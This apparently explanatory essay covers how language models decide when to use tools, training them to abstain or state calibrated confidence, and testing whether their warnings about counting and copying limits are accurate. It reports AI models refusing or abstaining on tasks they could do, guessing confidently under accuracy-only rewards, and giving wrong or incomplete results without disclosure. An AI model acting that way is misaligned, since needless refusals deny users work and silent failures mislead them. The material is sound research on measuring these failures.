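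p < 1 − c/50.

If a call to run code takes six seconds, the model should make it whenever its chance of success without the call is below 99.8%, which is probably true for all but very short lists. If the model has to retype the list first, the call is better when its chance of copying the list correctly is more than 0.2 percentage points higher than its chance of success without the call. Claude Sonnet 5 should therefore use a program for a list of 200 letters even if it has to copy them.

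Models do not follow anything like this rule. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models 4,000 arithmetic problems. They ran each model ten times on every problem without tools, and classed a problem as needing a calculator for that model if the model got it wrong even once. Then they offered each model a calculator and recorded whether the model called it. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

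| Model | No call when needed | Call when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 31% |

Three of the four models skipped the calculator on most of the problems where they needed it. The standard is strict, since a model that was right nine times out of ten still counted as needing help, but it suits arithmetic, where using a calculator takes almost no effort. When given a search tool for factual questions, all four models skipped more than half of the searches they needed, including Qwen3-8B, which had called the calculator too often.

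Cheng and colleagues could often predict from a model's internal states whether it needed a tool, especially for arithmetic. They could also predict whether it would call one, but in the late layers the two predictions relied on almost unrelated features. In most cases where the model made an unneeded call or missed a needed one, its internal states correctly indicated whether it needed the tool, but its action didn't match. This suggests that making models better at recognizing when they need a tool would not be enough to fix the problem, although the models may not use these internal signals.

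Unneeded calls are common too. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that leading models called a tool 19.8% of the time when every available tool was irrelevant to the question. For counting, an extra call to a code interpreter wastes a few seconds, but a web search for the length of a pasted list cannot help. Newer models still misjudge when tools help. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's calls did not cleanly separate cases where a tool was useful from those where it was useless or harmful.

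General instructions about tool use are imprecise. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that prompts discouraging tool use also cut calls on hard tasks, where the models needed them. A narrower instruction could tell the model to use code under a visible condition, such as when it has to count more than 20 items. Anthropic's April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 take this narrower approach to refusals, requiring Claude to search for a relevant tool before it tells a user that it lacks access to something.

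## Training models to know and state these limits

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, and developers often train models on the same kind of score. Under that rule, a guess never scores lower than admitting a limit. If a model asked to count 400 letters has a 2% chance of guessing the total, its guess earns 0.02 points on average, while "I can't count that many reliably" always earns zero.

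*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is a main reason models still give confident wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews score this way. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair reply with some invented details.

Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not help. Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 that instruction and asked how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word has only one. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better and gave answers as high as 7.

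The choice of training tasks can have a similar effect. *Recognizing Limits* (2024) points out that a model trained only on tasks it can do learns to attempt everything, because no example shows it declining a task.

### Penalising wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers. Let t be the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores on average

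p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from 67%.)

| Chance of being right | Average score, ordinary grading | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
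| 2% | 0.02 | −2.92 |

The earlier 80% threshold for replies that go straight to a program follows the same formula, with a penalty of 4.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in each prompt, as some school exams do. But a stated penalty has little effect on models that have not been trained with one. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a partial exception, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters that took a stated threshold into account but gave its own confidence about one and a half times as much weight.

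Mohamadi and colleagues therefore built the penalty into training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The tasks were logic puzzles in which the model had to work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for each penalty.

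| Penalty | Answering pays above | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 15% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | under 2% | about 10% of easy puzzles, 60% of hard ones |
| 10 | 91% | under 1% | about 10% of easy puzzles, over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | 95% | none | all puzzles |

With moderate penalties, the model learned to abstain mostly when it would have been wrong. The effect was weaker for a larger model on competition mathematics, where raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems.

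### One model for several thresholds

A developer would rather not train a separate model for each threshold, since the same product may handle requests with different stakes, such as counting letters for a joke or for an invoice. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model with different penalties stated in the prompts. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 for the separately trained models.

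*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces an earlier failure of this kind to the way GRPO, a popular training method, normalizes scores. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that four of eight replies are wrong and four abstain, and that abstaining scores 0. The wrong replies score −1 with a threshold of 50% and −9 with a threshold of 90%. Subtracting the average gives −0.5 and 0.5 at the 50% threshold, and −4.5 and 4.5 at the 90% threshold. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into −1 and 1, so the larger penalty has no extra effect on training.

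Their solution leaves out the division. Without it, the large penalties on prompts with high thresholds could dominate training, so He and colleagues gradually shrink all the scores for those prompts during training. This doesn't change the point at which answering becomes worthwhile, because the scores for right and wrong answers shrink by the same factor.

This worked much better. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a model with 4 billion parameters abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points.

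Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also left out the division, but raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions their model answered by only about two percentage points. Their scores are equivalent to shrinking high-threshold prompts fully from the start, and He and colleagues found that a model trained that way barely distinguished between thresholds. That may explain the result, but so may the smaller training set, which had only 504 questions, compared with 30,000 for He and colleagues.

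### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, and leave the decision about what to do with a doubtful answer for later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer, and gave it this reward:

1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

This is the usual point for a right answer minus the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

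p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. The average reward is then p², which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 40% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.16 if it states 40% confidence, and −0.09 if it states 90%.

Both parts of the reward are needed. If training used the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong count for a list of 12 items and stating 0% confidence. The choice of confidence score matters too. With a logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model honestly stated 50% confidence. It would earn more, zero, by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence.

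Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the prompts, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and then a numerical confidence score.

Calibration error here is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. The last column of the table is an average over six other sets of questions.

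| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little or no loss of accuracy. The AUROC was still a modest 0.69, so the model had learned to estimate how often it was right better than it had learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Prompting helped much less. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for right answers to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

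The method doesn't always work without careful tuning. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 during 437 steps of training with a similar reward, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. A possible reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model nearly always says about 90%, training has few lower values to reinforce. The same would apply to a model that never declines to count. Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate given replies, could introduce the missing responses before reinforcement learning begins. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, supervised training on the model's own internal signals reduced the calibration error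 to 0.03.

### Confidence before the attempt

The model that Damani and colleagues trained states its confidence after answering, but a model deciding whether to count or run a program needs a confidence estimate before it starts.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. If a model solves a problem in 6 of 16 attempts, the target for the first estimate is 37.5% in all 16, because nothing in the prompt shows which attempts will succeed. The target for the second estimate is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the others.

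On mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model to 0.028, compared with 0.092 for the method of Damani and colleagues. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods differed little (0.022 and 0.029). These figures are all for the estimate given after the answer. Finlay and colleagues did not report them for the estimate given beforehand, so the study is weaker evidence about confidence stated in advance than its design suggests.

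One of their comparison models stated its confidence only before answering. At 30 billion parameters, its calibration error was 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.51. It had apparently learned its average success rate and gave nearly the same number for every problem. The comparison used a simplified version of another group's method, and the original might do better.

The early estimate was also harder to train. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the estimate soon collapsed to a few values and never recovered. They had to train it alone first, for 400 of the 500 steps in the smaller model. The reward for the early estimate varies little across attempts at the same problem, so the rewards that depend on whether each answer is right outweigh it.

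### Training on a model's own results

The best reply to use in a training example depends on the model. For a list of 200 items, a warning about miscounting is right if the model loses count at 90 but wrong if it can count to 600. Developers therefore cannot write one set of replies and use it for every model.

*R-Tuning* (2023) was an early attempt to match the training labels to what the model knew. It compared a model's answers with the correct ones and used the results to train the model to express uncertainty about what it did not know. One version, trained to say that it did not know, refused nearly everything in several sets of unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models rarely refused. The models tested were small, early ones such as LLaMA-7B.

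Terven and colleagues had more success with a model's own results than with penalties. They collected four answers from Qwen3-14B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and marked all 8,000 right or wrong. They then trained a copy of the model to estimate the probability that an answer was right, and showed only answers whose probability was above the threshold. Compared with using the original model's judgments after a simple correction, this raised the share of new trivia questions answered from 20% to 31% and reduced the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%.

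Training models on the outcomes of their own work may teach them which tasks are hard better than it teaches them which attempts went wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents this way. The AUROC for ranking tasks by difficulty early in an attempt rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though only one version's gain was statistically significant. The agents did not get reliably better at telling good attempts at a task from bad ones. For counting, recognizing hard tasks matters more, because the model has to know which lists are too long for it.

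No published study seems to have used any of these methods to train a model on counting long lists or exact copying. The results above come mostly from factual, mathematical and scientific questions. The liar puzzles come closest to these tasks, because a program can check the answers and the puzzles get harder as the number of islanders grows.

Counting and copying should be easier to train on than most of these tasks, because a program can label the examples automatically. If it generates a list of 237 letters, the correct count is already set, and it can compare a copy with the original character by character. A developer could run the model 20 times on lists of each length and use its success rate as the target for the confidence it states before an attempt. At about 2,000 tokens per attempt, 200 lengths would take 8 million tokens, which is very little compute compared with training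 a large model.

Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of 11 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Pooling results for neighbouring lengths would reduce the error.

Developers should also include extra lists with lengths near the point where the model starts to fail. Claude Fable 5 goes from mostly right to mostly wrong between 313 and 345 items. If a developer spread the lists evenly between 1 and 3,000 items, only about 1% would fall in that range, and the model could score well on average without learning exactly where it starts to fail.

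The same results could also provide supervised examples of good replies. In these examples, the model would simply give the count for a list well within its limit. For a longer list, it would run a program if it had a code interpreter. Otherwise, it would explain that it cannot count that many items reliably and suggest a spreadsheet.

### Limits that move

A model that memorises "I lose count at about 90 items" has learned a fact about one version of the model and one kind of list. Claude Sonnet 5's limit is 89 items for comma-separated lists but 19 for lists separated by section signs, so with that memorised limit it would give no warning on most of the section-sign lists it got wrong. Teaching it the lower limit instead would cause false warnings on most comma-separated lists of 20 to 89 items.

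Labels based on one version's results can be wrong for the next. Labels from Claude Opus 4.6 would have made Opus 4.7 far too confident, and reusing old labels for a model that had improved would make it warn about tasks it could now do.

Even one round of training can make its own labels out of date, because it may change how far the model can count. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem. In Finlay and colleagues' method, the target comes from the model's current attempts, so it changes as the model does. A developer who trains on a fixed set of examples should measure the model again afterward and correct the labels if the limit has changed.

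It may be better to keep the limit out of the model's parameters. A developer could measure it for each release and state it in the instructions that start every conversation, where it is easy to update. Training would then only have to teach the model to follow a stated limit, much as He and colleagues trained a model to follow a stated threshold. Different kinds of list would still need different limits, and Dai and Fan's results provide no formula for converting a model's limit for commas into one for section signs.

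Training on many symbols and separators might teach the model to recognise the harder ones for itself. Whether this would work is unknown, partly because nobody has explained why some symbols are so much harder to count than others.

### Learning to abstain too much

A model can avoid every wrong answer by never answering. In the puzzle experiment, the model trained with a penalty of 20 for each wrong answer abstained on every puzzle, which earns zero points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle even under a penalty of 20, so training with the higher penalty failed to find the better policy of answering some of the puzzles.

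The model trained with a penalty of 10 went through a similar phase. It abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles about 80 steps into training, but on only 10% by step 300. A developer who stopped training at around step 80 would have had a model that abstained on nearly all the easy puzzles.

Models also sometimes abstain on problems they could solve. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each puzzle on which the model with a penalty of 1 had abstained, up to 64 times, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. It had initially abstained on 19.5% of the puzzles, so it eventually solved about three-quarters of those. Retrying makes sense for a puzzle because another line of reasoning may work, but it is much less promising for a list far longer than a model can count.

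Abstention training can also reduce the number of answers without making them more reliable. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two Trust-Align models, which their developers had trained to answer only from supplied documents. Out of 1,000 questions, one model declined 395 that had an answer and the other declined 401. The versions without this training got 43% and 52% of those right. On the questions they attempted, the Trust-Align models were about as accurate as the versions without the training (52% against 50%, and 57% against 61%). The test also accepted answers from a model's own knowledge, so the restriction they had been trained to follow did not suit it.

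Offering an "Unknown" option can have a similar effect. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models chose "Unknown" on some questions with two possible answers. Without that option, they got about 66% of those questions right, where guessing would give 50%. This does not by itself show that the models were too cautious, since abstaining at 66% is correct if the threshold for answering is 75%. More worryingly, the models attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the questions being unanswerable rather than to their own limits. A model that says a list "cannot be counted" makes the same mistake, and may discourage the user from counting it with a program.

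For counting and copying, developers can measure unnecessary refusals directly and correct them. If a model declines to count a list of 60 items but counts lists of that length correctly 98% of the time when told to answer, the refusal was unnecessary and training can penalize it. Training should therefore include plenty of short lists that the model ought to count without comment.

### New kinds of task

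The calibration that Damani and colleagues achieved on HotpotQA only partly carried over to other questions. The calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21, which was still much lower than without the confidence reward. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Its calibration error was 0.08 on TriviaQA but 0.30 on SimpleQA, where it answered only 5% of the questions correctly.

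Even a small change of material can cause problems. Terven and colleagues trained their judge on TriviaQA and then tried it on NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. Of the answers it let through, 43% were wrong, and the system scored worse than one that always abstained. The judge still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but the probabilities it assigned were too high for the new questions. Strict grading caused some of these errors by rejecting valid answers. After a person checked part of the grading, the score was still slightly negative.

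Larger changes are harder still. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent benefit from transferring confidence signals in models' internal states between factual recall, logic and mathematics. Transfer can also fail when the questions are similar but the form of the judgment changes. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), training models to state their confidence in one answer did not make them better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training them to make that choice did not improve their stated confidence. Training on both tasks worked slightly better on unfamiliar questions than training on one.

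Mohamadi and colleagues had better results. They trained a model with penalties on one set of medical exam questions, and the trade-off between errors and abstentions carried over to another set. But those two sets are much more alike than trivia, where the model may lack a fact, and counting, where missing facts aren't the problem.

A developer who wants a model to know its limits in counting and copying should therefore include both in its training, along with related tasks such as writing to an exact length. The examples for each task should also vary. If every list in the training data consists of the letter a and commas, the model may learn to be careful only with that pattern and still confidently give a wrong total for a row of section signs (§).

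## Testing whether a model's warnings are accurate

A developer who trains a model to warn about its limits has to check that the warnings appear on the right requests. No published test seems to do this for long counts or exact copies. The test proposed below combines methods from research on related problems.

The right reply depends on the model, so one answer key cannot work for every model. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a paper on scoring abstention, suggests grouping questions by a visible measure of difficulty. For counting, list length is one such measure.

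### The test step by step

1. Find the model's boundary. Ask it to count lists of increasing length, require a bare number so that it has to try, and fit the boundary as Dai and Fan did.
2. Choose lists on both sides of the boundary. Report those close to it separately, because the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong there.
3. Give the model these lists with an ordinary request, each in a new conversation, and let it reply however it likes. Repeat each request several times.
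4. Record what each reply delivered (a complete result, part of one, or nothing) and, separately, whether it told the user about a problem. A program marks the results right or wrong.
5. In other conversations, ask the model for its chance of success before it tries.

The same steps work for copying, with longer and longer texts in place of lists. If the product has a code interpreter, the tester should leave it on throughout, since it changes what the model can do.

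Step 4 needs separate records of warnings and answers because a reply can contain both. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) altered models' internal states to make them abstain, and used a judge to record abstentions and attempted answers separately. Qwen 3.5 abstained in 88% of its replies, and 60% of its replies both abstained and attempted an answer. A single label per reply would not have shown this overlap.

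A partial result should count as disclosed only if the reply states where it stopped.

### Three scores

The silent failure rate is the number of wrong or incomplete results the model gave without a warning, divided by the number of requests it did not complete correctly. The false warning rate is the share of tasks the model could do on which it warned or refused. The third score is the Brier score of the confidence the model stated in advance.

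Here, a model "could do" a task if it was right more than half the time on lists of the same length when it had to answer. A warning about a very long list therefore isn't false just because the model happened to get that list right.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used the same threshold for puzzles in which a model must combine numbers to reach a target. It sorted the results by whether the model could solve the puzzle and whether the model refused. Qwen3-32B attempted a puzzle beyond its ability in 20% of cases and refused one it could solve in 3.4%. On the hardest puzzles, it refused only about 30% of those it could not solve and about 10% of those it could. The paper's "futile rate", the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing, is close to the silent failure rate, but the paper had no category for a wrong answer with a warning.

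### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 lists shorter than its boundary and 100 longer ones, and it counts 96 of the short lists and 12 of the long ones correctly. It is right 108 times and wrong 92 times. Dai and Fan used these success rates of 96% and 12% in their simulations. The table compares four ways the model could warn, assuming it also gives a number every time.

| When the model warns | Silent failure rate | False warning rate | Stated confidence | Brier score |
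|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0% | always 99% | 0.45 |
| Always | 0% | 100% | always 10% | 0.44 |
| At random, half the time | 50% | 50% | always 54% | 0.25 |
| On 90 long lists and 5 short ones | 14% | 5% | 95% below, 10% above | 0.07 |

In the last row, the model gives no warning on 13 of its 92 wrong answers. Nine of the 13 are on long lists, and the other 4 are its only wrong answers on short lists.

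A model can get a false warning rate of 0% by never warning, or a silent failure rate of 0% by always warning, but either way it does badly on the other two scores. A model that warns at random on a share r of requests has, on average, a silent failure rate of 1 − r and a false warning rate of r. These add up to 100% whatever r is, so a model's warnings are informative only if its two rates add up to clearly less than 100%. In the last row, they add up to 19%.

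A model can score well on these measures without finishing tasks, so the tester should also report how many requests ended with a right result. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success, fallback and error rates, which add up to 100%. In one of its experiments, a small network could solve a maze or walk to a safe square for a smaller reward. Under standard training, it soon went to the safe square every time, so it made no errors but also solved no mazes.

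With 200 requests, small differences between models could easily be due to chance. The standard error is about 4 percentage points for a silent failure rate of 14% and 2 points for a false warning rate of 5%.

The results also depend on the length of the lists. A model that loses count at 90 items may warn about a list of 3,000 but not about one of 120. To compare two models fairly, a tester could find the length at which each one loses count, then use lists that are, for example, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 2 times that length.

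### Errors in the boundary

If the measured boundary is too high, the test will count sensible warnings as false, and if the boundary is too low, the test will count needless ones as accurate. Single scans can differ enough to cause these errors. Five of Dai and Fan's scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash put its boundary at 290, 346, 370, 386 and 394 items. A warning about a list of 330 items would be right by the first figure and false by the other four. A tester should therefore scan several times and leave out lengths on which the scans disagree.

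Each scan should also start with short lists. Some of Dai and Fan's repeat scans began at 80% of the previously measured capacity, so they could not have found a boundary below that point.

Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of tokens, did not make the results repeatable. With that setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's five boundaries still ranged from 370 to 424, the widest relative spread among the ten models Dai and Fan rescanned. Thirty-three of their 205 models did not offer the setting or ignored it.

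A limit on reply length can make a model seem worse at counting than it is. When Dai and Fan capped replies at 128 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its counting in prose and ran out of tokens, so the longest list it could count appeared to be between 39 and 65 items. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the same model could count at least 320 items. Anyone who relied on the lower figure would wrongly accept the model's warning that it might miscount a list of 200.

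The boundary also changes with the symbols and separators. In one scan, Llama 4 Maverick could count to 55 when each item was "a" but only to 5 when each was "aa". The tester therefore needs to measure the boundary for every kind of list in the test.

The model behind a name can change between measuring the boundary and testing the warnings. Dai and Fan caught the reseller that served one model under several names by sending 210 lists of 1 to 800 items and comparing the capacity and the particular wrong answers with earlier records. Running the same check before and after a test would reveal most substitutions. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had a capacity of 102 in Dai and Fan's main set of scans but 60 in two others. This gap is larger than usual between their scans and could be due to noise, different settings or a change in what Google was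 serving.

### How the prompt affects the warnings

How a tester words a request can greatly affect how often a model admits a problem. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents received a count from a faulty tool, along with a warning that the count was suspect, and reported it anyway in 64.4% of those runs. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%, although the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%.

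A test result is specific to the prompt as well as the model. The main run should use wording that a user might type, without mentioning that the model may decline.

Asking for a confidence estimate could also affect how often the model warns, because the model may take the question as a hint that the task is hard. The design therefore uses separate conversations to collect estimates. A tester could measure the effect by running additional trials, asking for an estimate in half of them, and comparing how often the model warns in each half.

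Testers have to find the limits of a model's ability from runs in which it must answer, because a refusal does not show that the model was unable to do the task.

Some models also abstain often, but with little regard to the question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models. The two error rates therefore add up to about 95% on average, barely better than abstaining at random. But the models may not have known the answers to many of the questions. If so, some abstentions were justified even when the right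 answer was among the choices.

### What existing tests measure

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public test of abstention. It contains more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that nobody could answer properly. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training.

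Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where developers train reasoning most heavily. Giving the models more tokens to reason with raised their accuracy but generally did not make them abstain more, and sometimes made them abstain less. The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of the final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

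These models were from 2025 or earlier, but some newer evidence shows the same pattern. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on instructions for a robot, each with an image of the scene. GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. On average, the six models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene and 2.6% of the time when the instruction could have meant more than one object.

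*AbstentionBench* does not test whether a model knows its own limits. A model could score well by noticing when a question lacks information, yet still miscount a list of 400 letters, where no information is missing. The benchmark's language-model judge also labels each reply only as abstaining or not, and counts caveats, partial answers and refusals all as abstention. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it wrongly labelled 12% of plain answers as warnings, a model that never warned would have a measured false warning rate of 12%. To measure rates of around 5%, testers would need a more accurate judge or people to check the replies.

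Kirichenko and colleagues focus on how often models abstain when they should, because the models they tested rarely abstained on answerable questions. It is safer to report both false and missed refusals, because models that make fewer errors of one kind can make more of the other. *RefusalBench* (2025), which covers questions about supplied documents, found a correlation of −0.78 between the two on one dataset. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses a paired design to measure both in agents.

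OpenAI tests how well models follow its Model Spec, which includes the guidance on uncertainty and long outputs. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test, which uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 specific points in the text-only parts of the Spec. Each conversation comes with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and the note, then grades the reply from 1 to 7. It grades each reply five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking.

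Guo and Wolfe do not give separate results for uncertainty or for long outputs, and with fewer than three conversations per point, such results would be rough. According to the instructions in OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, the code can run a single section or point, so outsiders could obtain these results. In the sample output there, GPT-4o mini complied 67% of the time in the section on seeking the truth and 39% in the section on doing the best work, but each section also covers many other rules.

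GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* asks developers to publish results for each behaviour in their specs and for the parts of each behaviour, such as "Express uncertainty". This would make the results more useful, but OpenAI's test would still have a gap because its notes are written in advance and are the same for every model. Such a note can settle whether a reply should invent the MD5 hash of "gremlin", which no model is likely to know, but not whether a count of 200 items needs a warning, since that depends on the model's own limit. The test's conversations also predate OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the Spec.

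### Silent failures in products

Audits of real conversations suggest that developers cannot rely on users to report failures. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% of them as containing a failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these failed conversations, and the failure was clearly visible from the conversation in only 12%.

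Whether a failure counts as "invisible" here depends on how the user reacted, and a user might say nothing even after a clear warning. Most of the conversations also had only one user message, so the user had no chance to complain in a later one. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%, still too high to rely on complaints to detect failures.

Potts and Sudhof updated the results by having four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the one-message requests. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. The users never saw these replies, so the comparison is better evidence that models have improved than that users still miss the errors.

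Some silent failures start outside the model. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents eight weeks of incidents in an agent system in daily use. In one, a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the model's input should have contained news. The model turned the errors into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. A test of counting or copying would not detect this kind of failure, because the model's input was already wrong.

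### Signals from outside the model

The software around a model can detect some failures even if the model gives no warning. Many APIs return a status showing whether each reply ended normally or reached the output limit, and an application can use it to tell the user that the text is incomplete. This status would have identified the replies in Dai and Fan's tests that ran out of tokens before giving an answer. It would also have shown whether truncation caused the incomplete lists of numbers in the study of copying into code.

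The status shows how a reply ended, not whether it is correct. A reply still ends normally when the model counts 197 items in a list of 297, leaves forty rows out of a table, or replaces half the code in a file with a comment. It also ends normally when the model stops well before its output limit, so the status misses much of the incomplete work.

A web request's status can also be misleading. For two models that Dai and Fan tried to test, the provider's server failed, but their software received code 200, which means success, with the error message inside the reply. A program that checked only the code would have recorded an empty answer and counted it as the model's failure. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes similar faults in systems that connect applications to several model providers, where the service can appear to work normally while it corrupts a conversation's history.

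To detect wrong content, a program needs something to compare it with. It can compare a copy with the original. For a count from a database, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* proposes checking that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't equals the total. When a quarter of the tool's responses were faulty, a system that blocked answers lacking such evidence answered 67% of the tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with about 25% without the check.

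A developer could try the same check on a model's own counting by asking for the number of a's, the number of b's and the total in a mixed list. The three requests should go in separate conversations, because a model that sees its earlier answers can adjust the last one to match. The counts could add up and still be wrong, since a model that miscounts tends to make the same kinds of error each time.
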